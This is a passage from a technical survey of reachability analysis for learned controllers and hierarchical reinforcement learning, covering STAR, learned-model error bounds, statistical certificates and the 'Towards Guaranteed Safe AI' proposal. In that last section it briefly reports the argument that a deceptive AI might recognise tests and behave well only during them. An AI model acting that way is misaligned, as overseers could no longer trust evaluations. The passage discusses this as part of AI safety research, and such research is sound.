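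STAR, short for Spatio-Temporal Abstraction via Reachability, deals with this by adding an agent between the planner and the controller. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, name the three agents as follows:

- **The Commander** picks a region every 30 steps and learns from the task reward.
- **The Tutor** picks a point every 10 steps, and its reward is minus the agent's distance from the centre of the Commander's region.
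- **The Controller** picks an action at every step, and its reward is minus the distance from the Tutor's point.

The Tutor can set a point a short way ahead even if the region is on the other side of the maze. This gives the Controller a target it can learn to reach, and the Controller's runs eventually supply the data for a split. STAR treats the Tutor and Controller as a single policy and analyses its reachable set. When the Commander explores, it favours subgoal regions that the analysis has marked as reachable.

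The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with a 30-dimensional state and eight motor commands. In Ant Maze, it had to walk round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a pit and cross on top of it. In Ant Maze Cam, a barrier opened only after the robot had looked at a camera from the right spot. The corridors were 8 units wide, and an evaluation run succeeded if the robot got within 5 units of the exit. The rewards were easier to learn from than GARA's, because the robot received one at every step, based on its distance from the exit.

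Averaged over 10 runs, STAR reached a higher success rate in fewer steps than the four methods it was compared with. GARA could not solve even Ant Maze, the easiest task. HRAC, the method from Zhang and colleagues that limits subgoals to those at most *k* steps away, failed on Ant Fall and Ant Maze Cam. LESSON, which bases its subgoals on slowly changing features, did not learn good subgoals for Ant Maze Cam. It may have ignored the direction the robot faces because that can change quickly.

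STAR also refined its regions in sensible places. In Ant Maze, the smallest regions were near tight corners. In Ant Fall, after about 3 million steps, STAR had made the area just behind the movable block, where the robot has to cross the pit, its own region. The Commander chose that region more often than any other.

GARA's failure shows that regions alone weren't enough on Ant Maze. The comparison with HIRO suggests that the regions did help, because STAR's two lower agents work much like HIRO's planner and controller. But neither the GARA paper nor the STAR paper compares its regions with regions made by a simpler rule, such as a regular grid, so it's hard to tell how much of STAR's advantage comes from reachability analysis and how much from having a third agent that chooses among a few regions.

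### What the theorems prove

Zadem and colleagues prove two theorems about this kind of partition, which apply to both GARA and STAR. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that no single step can take the agent further than some distance R_max. Consider the best possible route to the final goal, and call the states at its handovers g₀, g₁, …, gₘ. A partition is "reachability-aware" for this route if it meets four conditions:

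- Every state belongs to its own region.
- Different handover states on the route are in different regions.
- An optimal controller takes every state in each of these regions into the next one in exactly *k* steps.
- All the states in the final region have a reward within ε of the reward at the goal.

The first theorem says that planning with such regions, instead of exact points, loses only a limited amount of reward. If no region on the route is more than B across, the loss is at most

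[(1 − γᵐᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)] × (kR_max + B),

where γ is the discount factor. The argument compares the best route with a route that only has to pass through the same regions. At each handover, both are in the same region, so they are at most B apart. Between handovers, the gap can grow by at most 2R_max per step, because the two routes could move in opposite directions. They have to be back in a common region after *k* steps, so the gap can grow for only half of that time, which adds at most kR_max. The reward is minus the distance to the goal, so it can never differ by more than the gap between the routes. The fraction in front adds up these differences over the whole journey.

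For a robot that moves at most 0.1 units per step, with *k* = 30 and regions 8 units across, the permitted gap is 11 units at every step. In a corridor 8 units wide, this bound barely constrains the robot's route. If the regions have no size limit, the bound is even looser, because the gap can grow for half the journey.

The second theorem is that a finite number of splits produces a reachability-aware partition. The proof starts with two regions, the final region and everything else. The first split separates a set that contains gₘ₋₁ and reaches the final region. The next separates a set that contains gₘ₋₂ and reaches the set just found, and so on back to the start. Burridge and colleagues used the same backward construction to choose controllers for their batting robot.

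The theorem counts only splits after which one of the two new parts truly reaches its target under an optimal controller. It doesn't guarantee that GARA or STAR will find such splits, which would require the exact reachable set. It also allows the two parts to have any shape, but the algorithms can only produce boxes. If the true boundary is a diagonal line, no finite number of boxes can follow it exactly, although a small enough box around the right state may still work.

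Both proofs rely on the environment being deterministic. If actions can slip at random, the same starting state can lead to the target on one run and miss it on the next, so no split would separate the successes from the failures. Zadem and colleagues say stochastic environments would need a different reachability property and leave this to future work.

### Why the volume ratio is not a proof

If Ai2's enclosure lies inside the target, the forward model predicts arrival from every start in the box. GARA and STAR only require a large enough share of the enclosure to overlap the target, so they lose this guarantee.

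If the forward model in the worked example were F(s) = s + 1.46 instead, the box [1.5, 2] would lead to [2.96, 3.46], and 92% of that interval would be inside the target [3, 6]. With an upper threshold of 0.9, GARA would put the whole box on its list of reaching sets, even though a robot that starts at 1.5 would end at 2.96, just short of the target.

The share of starts that miss the target can be much larger than the share of the enclosure that lies outside it. Suppose a controller stops just short of the target from half of its starts. The starts from 0 to 0.5 end between 2.95 and 3, while those from 0.5 to 1 end inside the target, spread over [3, 4]. The enclosure is then [2.95, 4], and 95% of it lies inside the target, so GARA would accept the box even though nearly half of the starts miss.

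The ratio can also be misleading in the other direction. If Ai2's enclosure is much too large, most of it may lie outside the target even when the agent reaches the target from every start. Zadem and colleagues explain in the appendix to the STAR paper that such errors make exact inclusion very difficult to verify, and they call the ratio a heuristic.

Another problem is that STAR's formula divides the overlap by the volume of the target, whereas GARA divides by the volume of the enclosure. STAR's acceptance threshold is 0.7. In the original example, the box [0, 4] has an overlap of 2.5 with a target of length 3, for a ratio of 0.83, so STAR's formula would accept it without any split, although every start below 1.5 fails. The box [2, 4], from which every start succeeds, has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the threshold, and cutting it into smaller pieces would lower the ratio further. The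 formula may be a misprint, because the paper's explanation in words, that most of the reached states should be in the target, fits GARA's formula better. Even with GARA's formula, a threshold of 0.7 could accept a box from which almost 30% of starts fail in an example this simple.

The theorems don't close these gaps, because they describe an idealised version of the algorithm:

| | In the theorems | In the STAR experiments |
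|---|---|---|
| Controller | Optimal | Still in training |
| Reachable set | Exact | Enclosure of a trained network's predictions |
| Test for arrival | The whole set lies in the target | A volume ratio of at least 0.7 |
| State | All variables | Two to five hand-picked features |
| Pairs of regions | Every handover on the best route | Pairs visited in the last episode |

Any error in the forward model adds to these gaps, because even strict inclusion would hold only for the network's predictions. GARA and STAR also wait for the controller to stabilize before splitting a region, but training then continues, so even a strict proof would no longer apply.

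None of this undermines the learning results, because a region only has to give the planner a useful choice during learning, and a loose test that creates fewer regions may work better than a strict one. Neither paper claims to certify the finished agent, and the success rates come from sample runs. In STAR's evaluation, every run had to reach the same fixed exit, so even a perfect success rate would be weak evidence about the other states in each region.

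A stricter version could keep a third list for undecided boxes. It would accept a box only if the whole enclosure lies in the target, reject it only if the enclosure and target don't overlap, and stop at a fixed depth. The workshop paper describes these two exact tests, but has no list for the cases in between. With F(s) = s + 1.4, five rounds of halving would prove arrival from every start in [1.625, 4] and leave only [1.5, 1.625] undecided, with the true boundary at 1.6. The guarantee would still cover only the forward model. After freezing the controller, an analyst could run this check once on each handover in a finished plan, without slowing the learning.

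### Later work on learned regions

In *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?*, Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025) gave language models instructions for a robot, such as "go right past the wall, then up, then left", and asked for the matching sequence of STAR's regions. They scored each answer by its overlap with a reference sequence, where 1 is a perfect match. In Ant Maze, all four models scored 1 with the coarsest partition. With the finest, o3-mini scored 0.87 and Claude 3.7 scored 0.34. In a separate test on Ant Fall, o3-mini scored low on the part of the route after the robot had moved the block, except with the coarsest partition.

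These results complicate the claim that learned regions are easy to interpret, since the splits that make regions more useful to the agent can make them harder to describe. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Ma and colleagues measured only the translation and didn't test whether the robot could follow the resulting sequence.

Other recent work shares parts of GARA's approach. *DHP* (2025) plans with a learned, discrete measure of reachability and supports its method with the performance of the trained agents. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves a formal relation between values in a planner's simplified model and those in the full environment. Its algorithm refines the simplified model by sampling, without enclosing sets of states.

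*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) comes closer to supporting a proof. It also divides a continuous state space into regions and learns about the motion from data, but it learns bounds on the motion instead of a single prediction. For each region and control input, it uses these bounds to under-approximate and over-approximate the set of regions the system can reach next. The under-approximation includes only regions that lie entirely inside the inner bound. If every region in the over-approximation were part of the target, the system would be guaranteed to reach the target as long as the learned bounds hold.

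## When the model of the environment is learned

To compute a reachable set, a tool needs a model of how the environment responds to the agent. For the benchmark cars and drones, that model was a set of known equations. Many agents have no such equations and instead predict what happens next with a network trained on recorded runs, as GARA does with its forward model. A proof about that network applies to the robot only if someone can bound the network's prediction error.

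### A network that acts and a network that predicts

The verifier analyzes the same controller weights that run on the robot, so a bound on the network's outputs also bounds the robot's actions, apart from rounding errors. But a learned forward model only approximates the environment, so the robot may overshoot the subgoal even if all the model's predictions lie inside it.

Gupta's *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* presents a method for checking controllers that plan with a learned model. The method gives a yes or no answer on whether a set of starting states is safe under bounded noise. A yes holds on the hardware only if the noise bound also covers the model's errors.

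Developers usually measure a forward model by its mean squared error on recorded states, which does not bound its worst-case error. Suppose a model is exact on 9,999 test states and wrong by 1 metre on one. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, the same as for a model that is wrong by 1 centimetre everywhere. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the error can exceed 0.1 metres on up to 1% of the test states (0.0001/0.1²), but a proof that relies on a 0.1-metre bound needs that share to be zero.

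The average also covers only states like those in the recordings. If the robot never drove faster than 1 metre per second while collecting data, the model has no examples of skidding. A planner may even tend to choose routes through badly modelled regions, because these routes can look quicker than they are.

### How prediction error grows

Suppose the learned model is never wrong by more than e in one step. Let F be the real closed loop and F̂ the learned one, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of F̂, which means that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart one step later. If a real run and a predicted run start together and are dₖ apart after *k* steps, then

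dₖ₊₁ = |F(sₖ) − F̂(ŝₖ)| ≤ |F(sₖ) − F̂(sₖ)| + |F̂(sₖ) − F̂(ŝₖ)| ≤ e + Ldₖ.

The first term is the new error and the second is the old error, stretched by the model. Since d₀ = 0, adding up the steps gives

dₖ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1, the sum is ke. An analyst who widens the model's *k*-step reachable set by this amount in every direction gets a set that contains every real run. With e = 0.01, the widening is:

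| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 455 |

The corridor robot that halves its distance to the 4-metre mark at each step has L = 0.5. If its model is wrong by up to 0.1 metres per step, the widening at step 3 is 0.175, and the interval from 3.5 to 3.625 becomes 3.325 to 3.8, which extends below the subgoal's lower edge at 3.4. One step later the widened interval is 3.5625 to 4, which fits, so the model error delays the proof by a step but doesn't prevent it.

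L must describe the whole closed loop, for the same reason that a tool must keep the link between state and action. In the earlier example, where x′ = x + u and u = −0.5x, combining separate constants for the motion and the controller gives 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, although the loop has L = 0.5. With e = 0.01, using 1.5 would give a widening of about 66 after 20 steps instead of 0.02. Tools can often get a tighter bound than the formula by widening the set by e at every step and then passing it through the model, because this uses the set's actual shape instead of a single worst-case L.

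The bound e also has to hold wherever the real robot might go, and the analyst doesn't know in advance where that is. One solution is to establish e on some region and then check that the widened sets stay inside it. If a set leaves the region, the guarantee holds only up to that point.

A model that predicts *k* steps ahead at once, like GARA's, avoids this compounding. Its set needs widening only once, but by the worst-case error of the *k*-step prediction, which can be much harder to bound. If each step can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, two starts 1 centimetre apart may end up 38 centimetres apart after 20 steps. With recordings 1 centimetre apart, it is then hard to tell what happens between them. The model also gives no information about obstacles along the way. Its predictions depend on the controller that produced the recordings, whereas a one-step model that takes the action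 as input can be reused with another controller.

### Worst-case bounds on model error

Known physics is the most reliable source of an error bound. An engineer who has the right equations but knows only that the friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.6 can treat friction as a disturbance with that range. Without equations, data can still give a worst-case bound, but only with an assumption about the states between the recorded ones.

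Methods commonly assume a Lipschitz constant for the real motion. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) also assumes that noise stays within a known zonotope. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, instead use a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the true and learned motion. This constant can be small if the model is good. For example, suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.002 at every recorded state, the error changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.05 of a recorded one. The error is then at most 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.007 everywhere.

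The weak point is the Lipschitz constant. The steepest change between any two recorded states is only a lower bound on it, since a steeper change may occur between them. Knuth and colleagues therefore estimate a constant that is valid with a chosen probability, and the guarantee for the resulting plan depends on that estimate. They tested their planner on learned models of a quadrotor and a robot arm. A planner that used the same models but ignored the error bound could drift from its plan and become unsafe. Contact with a wall breaks the Lipschitz assumption, because a tiny difference in position can determine whether the robot bounces.

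*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020) uses a set of models consistent with the data, instead of a single model, and computes the states the system could reach under any of them. Suppose an analyst knows that a robot follows x′ = ax + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, but doesn't know a. In one recording the robot goes from 1 to 0.55, so a is between 0.45 and 0.65. In another it goes from 2 to 1.02, which narrows the range to [0.46, 0.56]. From a start anywhere in [1, 2], the next state must therefore be in [0.36, 1.22]. The exact interval, computed with the true value a = 0.5, is [0.4, 1.1].

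This works only if the noise bound is right. If the noise were actually as large as 0.3, the second recording could have shown the state moving from 2 to 1.3. The analyst would then conclude that a is between 0.6 and 0.65, which excludes the true value, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

The assumed type of model matters just as much. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) applies several versions of the method to a simulated chemical reactor. The version for linear systems missed some states the reactor can reach, because the reactor isn't linear. A polynomial version came closer. The Lipschitz version has a theoretical guarantee for such a system, but its sets were larger.

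### Guarantees that hold on average

Statistical methods need no Lipschitz constant or noise bound, but their guarantees don't cover every start. The best known is conformal prediction. Suppose a developer freezes the controller, runs the robot from 99 random starts, and measures how far each prediction for step 20 was from the truth. The 95th smallest error then bounds the error on the next run with at least 95% probability, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. This argument requires exchangeability, which means the new run must come from the same source as the old ones, so that every ordering of the runs is equally likely.

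That 95% is an average over both the starts and the possible sets of 99 calibration runs. For about one calibration set in forty, the true coverage is below 90%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds for the actual calibration set with a stated confidence.

A check over several steps needs a bound for each step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) treats the learned model as a series of separate predictors, one for each number of steps ahead, and calibrates them for a given policy and a fixed distribution of starting states. This avoids the Lᵏ growth, but the bounds' failure probabilities can add up. If each of 20 bounds holds with 99% probability, the probability that all of them hold may be as low as 80%.

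Scenario optimisation uses random samples in a similar way. In the version that Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, apply to learned reachable sets, the analyst simulates N random starts and counts the failures, *k*. The failure rate is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With no failures, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the calculation that gave a failure rate below 1% for 300 successful runs. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction gives the same bound here, and that it can be reduced to a scenario problem in general. Neither method can therefore avoid the problem of the thin strip of failing starts.

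A set that leaves out only a small share of runs can also miss those runs by a large distance. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes probability coverage from geometric accuracy, and shows that coverage implies accuracy only under further conditions on the motion and the distribution. A set that contains 99% of runs may leave out a rare skid that ends 2 metres outside it, so it isn't an over-approximation.

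The methods also differ in what survives a change:

| Basis of the guarantee | What it covers | After a new controller | After the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | Every start and allowed disturbance | Recompute the sets | Still valid if the change is within the assumed ranges |
| Lipschitz constant and data | Every state close enough to the data | Keep a one-step model if the data cover the new actions | Collect new data |
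| Set of models that fit the data | Every start, if the model type and noise bound are right | Recompute the sets | Collect new data |
| Conformal prediction | An average over starts | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |
| Scenario optimisation | A share of starts, with stated confidence | Resample | Resample |

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) and *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* describe extensions of conformal prediction that handle some changes in the distribution. One reweights the old runs, which requires knowing how much more likely each run has become, and another adjusts its bounds as new data arrive. An agent with subgoals causes such changes itself, because each stage starts where the previous one ended. When the planner learns a new route, the distribution of starting states changes too. A proof of the whole plan requires a minimum success rate, and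 an average from the old distribution can't replace it.

### Learned value functions

Even when the environment's equations are known, a proof can rely on a network that approximates their solution. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses a network to replace the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, because the grid is practical only up to about five state variables. The network takes a state and a time and outputs the value V. Training needs no precomputed solution. At randomly chosen points, it penalises the residual, which is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the differential equation, and any mismatch with the known value at the final time. The equation contains derivatives of V, so the network uses sine functions instead of ReLUs, whose derivatives are piecewise constant.

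Bansal and Tomlin's training took about 16 hours on a collision problem with two vehicles and three state variables. The mean squared error against the exact solution was 0.00019, but comparison with a grid solution showed 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. They also solved problems with nine and ten variables in 20 to 25 hours. These problems have no grid solution to compare against, so the evidence is simulated runs that looked right. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make a theoretical guarantee difficult.

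For a region to avoid, V is positive in safe states, so overestimating V is dangerous, while underestimating it is merely overcautious. *ConDR* (2026) traces the direction of this error to the sign of the residual. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses an architecture that prevents some overestimates. Its network can only subtract from a function that is already negative in known failure states, so it can never label a position inside a wall as safe. It can still wrongly label a state as safe when the robot is in front of the wall but moving too fast to brake in time.

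Lin and Bansal handle the remaining errors by counting a state as safe only if V exceeds zero by at least some margin δ. They then test the resulting set with simulated runs. On a three-vehicle problem, requiring no failures among the samples gave a certified volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing a few failures increased the volume to 0.81 but lowered the safety level to 99.974%.

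Subgoals often require an agent to reach one region while avoiding others, which proved much harder to certify. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the method certified no volume at the 99.99% level. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, the method certified a volume of 0.19. These guarantees cover the policy that the network induces, under the chosen distribution of starts, in a simulator without disturbances. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) adds worst-case disturbances, but its guarantee is also probabilistic.

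Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a worst-case bound instead. If the network is within ε₁ of the correct value at the final time T, and its residual is never above ε₂, then at any time t

|V_network − V_true| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

If the right-hand side is ε, the sign of V is certain wherever the network's value is above ε or below −ε, and the states in between stay undecided. To establish ε₁ and ε₂, a solver searches the whole region for a point that violates either limit. If it finds one, training resumes with extra samples nearby. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) also train on counterexamples and report larger certified regions and shorter certification times on all their benchmarks.

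Solanki and colleagues demonstrate the method on a point that moves along a line under a chosen acceleration, with a network of just 16 neurons. The solver proved ε = 0.3 in 23 minutes and found a counterexample to 0.27 within 22 seconds. After retraining, it proved 0.27 and then, in 92 minutes, 0.243. The method could not reach the next target, 0.2187. The starting region was a disc with a radius of 0.71, and raising its threshold by 0.243 would increase the radius to 0.86, which is a large margin for a system with two state variables.

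The contrast between these results supports the claim in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) that worst-case certificates require known dynamics or extra regularity conditions. Solanki and colleagues' method needs the equations of the dynamics, and its solver limits the size of the network. Sampling handles larger networks and more variables, but its guarantee doesn't cover every starting state.

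### Sampling while a drone races

In *From Global to Local* (March 2026), Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues use sampling to decide during a flight when a drone should rely on its learned policy. The drone has to overtake an opponent before a narrow gate without hitting the gate's edges or entering the air the opponent pushes downwards. The 12 state variables are the positions and velocities of both drones, which move according to known equations.

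The first stage produces a global certificate:

1. Draw 158 pairs of nearby starting states.
2. Simulate the learned policy from the first state in each pair, and apply the same actions from the second.
3. Record the largest distance between paired runs at each time step.
4. Certify a state if its simulated run reaches the target safely with enough margin to absorb these distances.

The number 158 comes from the formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is the number of quantities to estimate. Smith and colleagues use ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, which gives 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10%. These were the smallest values their time budget allowed.

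The global certificate is conservative, so a second stage tries to extend it during the flight. It takes the nearest point on the edge of the certified region, samples 158 starting states from a ball around it and simulates the learned policy from each. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude that starting state and repeats the test with new samples. Smith and colleagues count only the final batch as verification and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. The retries hardly matter here, because with a failure rate of 10%, all 158 runs in a batch would succeed only about six times in 100 million.

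Inside either certified region, the drone follows the learned policy. Elsewhere, a fallback planner simulates many possible action sequences and steers the drone towards the nearest certified region. The planner also takes over once the drone reaches the target set. In tests from 500 random starting points, this combination succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, the planner alone, or several methods with other safety measures.

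These results show that the certificates help in choosing between controllers, but the global certificate is weaker than its numbers suggest. The second run in each pair copies the actions of the first, whereas the real policy would react to its own state, so the test supports the claim that some controller could arrive, but not that this one will. The formula also covers each time step separately, while a safe run needs the bounds to hold at every step simultaneously. The same formula would require about 740 samples to cover 30 steps jointly. The true risk may be only slightly higher than 10%, because distances at neighbouring steps are closely related, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

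Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% applies to the distributions they sampled from, not to the states the drone meets in flight. The full computation is also too slow for the drone, which acts every 100 milliseconds. It took 126 milliseconds on average on a powerful desktop computer.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending model-based guarantees from robots to advanced AI systems. The approach combines a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification in that model. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible. The verifier can then produce a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on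 the probability of harm.

They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They also expect powerful AI to create situations that nobody has tested, whereas any empirical evaluation assumes that the tested inputs resemble those in deployment. Conformal and scenario guarantees have the same weakness.

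They grade world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which is where GARA's forward model would fall. Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, and level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws.

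The main objection they consider is that the world may be too complex or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. For example, under the error formula with L = 1.2, keeping the widening at 50 steps as small as it was at 5 would require a one-step error about 6,000 times smaller.

The first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but even with ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to justify ε for situations no one has observed, which is the original difficulty.

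They also argue that an AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But reliable action doesn't always need accurate long-range prediction. A robot that keeps measuring its distance to a mark and halving it will get close even with a poor model. A verifier also has to cover every outcome, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. But feedback can also keep L below 1, which makes proofs easier, so the objection is weakest for systems that constantly correct their errors.

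Their broadest reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They conclude that if no model is accurate enough to ensure a property, then presumably no method can ensure it. A critic can accept this and still doubt that the proof is worth the effort, because stating an assumption doesn't make it true. The stronger argument for the proposal is that other people can audit an explicit assumption and monitor whether it holds while the system runs.

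People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, and suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. This treats people as a disturbance, like a slippery floor, and involves the same trade-off between soundness and conservatism. If the set includes standing in a doorway indefinitely, no controller can guarantee that the robot will get through.

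## What high-dimensional states do to the guarantee

The benchmark quadrotor has 12 state variables, STAR's simulated ant has 30, and a 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. Engineers call the difficulty of analysing such states the curse of dimensionality. The term covers several problems, and a method can have one without the others.

### What grows, and how fast

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability stores a value for every point of a grid. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10⁸ points in four dimensions and 10¹² in six. At eight bytes per value, the first grid takes 0.8 gigabytes of memory and the second takes 8 terabytes.

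The number of boxes produced by splitting a starting set also grows exponentially with dimension. Halving every side of a box gives 16 boxes in four dimensions and about a billion in 30. At a millisecond per box, analyzing the billion would take about 12 days, and each side would still be half its original length. But a tool can skip sides that have no width. The quadrotor's starting set varies in only six of its 12 variables, so halving those six sides gives 64 boxes instead of 4,096.

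Small errors in length also compound into large errors in volume:

| | 4 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid points, at 100 per axis | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |
| Boxes after one cut per side | 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 1.07 billion |
| Share of a computed box inside the true one, if each side is 5% too long | 82% | 75% | 56% | 23% |

Excess volume undermines tests like GARA's, which accepts a box of starting states if a large enough share of the enclosure lies in the target. Suppose the true reachable set exactly fills the target, and the enclosure is 5% too long in every dimension. With a threshold of 0.7, the test succeeds in four dimensions and fails in 30.

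STAR's formula, as printed, divides by the volume of the target instead, so it can report a miss even when every start succeeds. Suppose the enclosure lies wholly inside the target but is half as long on every side. The overlap is then 25% of the target's volume with two features, 3% with five and 0.8% with seven. STAR counts anything below 1% as a miss, so with seven features it would report that no start reaches the target.

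Strict containment doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each side of the enclosure with the matching side of the target. But in 30 dimensions this requires 60 comparisons, and a single failure blocks the proof.

A single set takes little memory to describe, even in high dimensions. A box in 30 dimensions takes 60 numbers, and a zonotope with 300 generators takes about 9,000. A tool that follows a single set forwards therefore avoids exponential growth in computation until it has to split the set. Its errors can still be worse than in low dimensions. With boxes, the wrapping effect can lengthen a side by a factor of up to √n per rotation, which is about 5.5 in 30 dimensions.

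### Why the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty

Several results from the 2026 competition, together with Solanki and colleagues' proof for a learned value function, show how loosely dimension and difficulty are related:

| System | State variables | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a line | 2 | Value function with 16 neurons | Error bound of 0.243 proved in 92 minutes |
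| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 control steps, start 36 metres wide | No tool succeeded |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 control steps | One tool succeeded, from less than 3% of the starting volume |
| Rotating aircraft | 6 | 30 control steps | Three tools succeeded in 3 to 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 control steps, start varies in six variables | CORA succeeded in 33 seconds |

The width of the starting set can matter more than the number of variables. A straight band that encloses the curve y = x² over an interval of width w has to be w²/4 tall. The 36-metre docking square is 18 times as wide as the 2-metre one from the 2023 tests, so enclosing the same curve across its width would take a band 324 times as tall. A wider set also leaves more ReLUs undecided, which loosens the bounds on the network.

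Nonlinear motion, long horizons and larger networks add to the difficulty. If the motion is linear, the set can be propagated as a zonotope from one step to the next without error in any number of dimensions. If it is nonlinear, each step adds some error, so the cart's 500 steps are a serious problem even with four variables. Manganaris and colleagues argue that the growing complexity that made learned policies useful also limits how much confidence anyone can have in them.

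A result on a high-dimensional system is weak evidence that a method scales, unless the horizon, starting set and network are also demanding. This also applies to DiffReach's result with 72 state variables.

### Keeping only a few features

STAR avoids analysing 30 dimensions by giving its two upper agents a few hand-picked features. In Ant Maze, these are the robot's x and y coordinates. Ant Fall adds the robot's height, and Ant Maze Cam instead adds three orientation angles. Even five features are too many for one refinement to cut a region along every axis. Zadem and colleagues don't allow a new piece to be smaller than an eighth of the region it came from, so each refinement can halve a region at most three times in a row, which is enough to cut every axis once with three features.

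The more serious problem is that variables left out of the five features can determine whether the robot arrives. In Ant Maze Cam, two robots can stand in the same place, facing the same way, but only one can get through because the other hasn't yet looked at the camera that removes the block. None of the five features records whether the block is still there. Restoring the other 25 state variables wouldn't help, because all 30 describe the robot's own body. The state variables also omit the movable block in Ant Fall.

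A forward model has to predict a single outcome for both cases. Suppose the robot is at y = 3 after 30 steps if the block is in place and at y = 15 if the block is gone. If the two cases are equally common in the training data, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is y = 9, where no run ends. Ai2 would then correctly enclose the network's output, but the enclosure might contain neither real outcome. STAR still learned to solve this task, but its analysis can't certify a handover that depends on the block. Zadem and colleagues say that environments whose future depends on more than the current state would need a history component, and leave this to future work.

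A sound analysis has to allow for every value of the hidden variables. If ψ(s) stands for the features of the full state s, the possible next features from p are

F̄(p) = {ψ(F(s)) : ψ(s) = p}.

For the robot below the block, this set contains both y = 3 and y = 15, so the analysis correctly fails to prove that the robot gets through. Adding one yes-or-no feature for the block would separate the two cases. Choosing the right variables can therefore matter more than keeping many of them.

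### Cutting the system into subsystems

An analyst can divide the variables among several small subsystems instead of discarding some of them. Splitting a six-variable system into two four-variable subsystems that share two variables reduces the number of grid points from 10¹² to 2 × 10⁸.

Li (2020), in *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, draws a graph of which variables affect which and uses it to choose the subsystems. If a subsystem depends on a variable it doesn't contain, the method treats that variable as a disturbance and gets bounds on it from the other subsystems while the computation runs.

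A coasting robot shows why these bounds matter. Its speed v starts at no more than 1. At each step, the robot moves v units and then v halves. An analysis of position alone allows v to be anywhere in [0, 1] at every step, so it gives a maximum distance of 5 units over five steps. If a second analysis tracks the speed, it limits v to at most 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the maximum falls to 1.94 units, which is the farthest the robot can actually travel.

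Li's method works backwards from a region to avoid and over-approximates the states from which the system can't be sure of avoiding it. Any state outside the result is safe, but the method can also count some safe states as unsafe. Li tested it on a chain of four variables, each the rate of change of the one before, and found few errors compared with the exact answer at a horizon of one second. Li also tested it on a six-variable model of a car over two seconds. Li describes this as the first Hamilton-Jacobi analysis of a model that researchers had considered intractable, so there was no exact answer for comparison.

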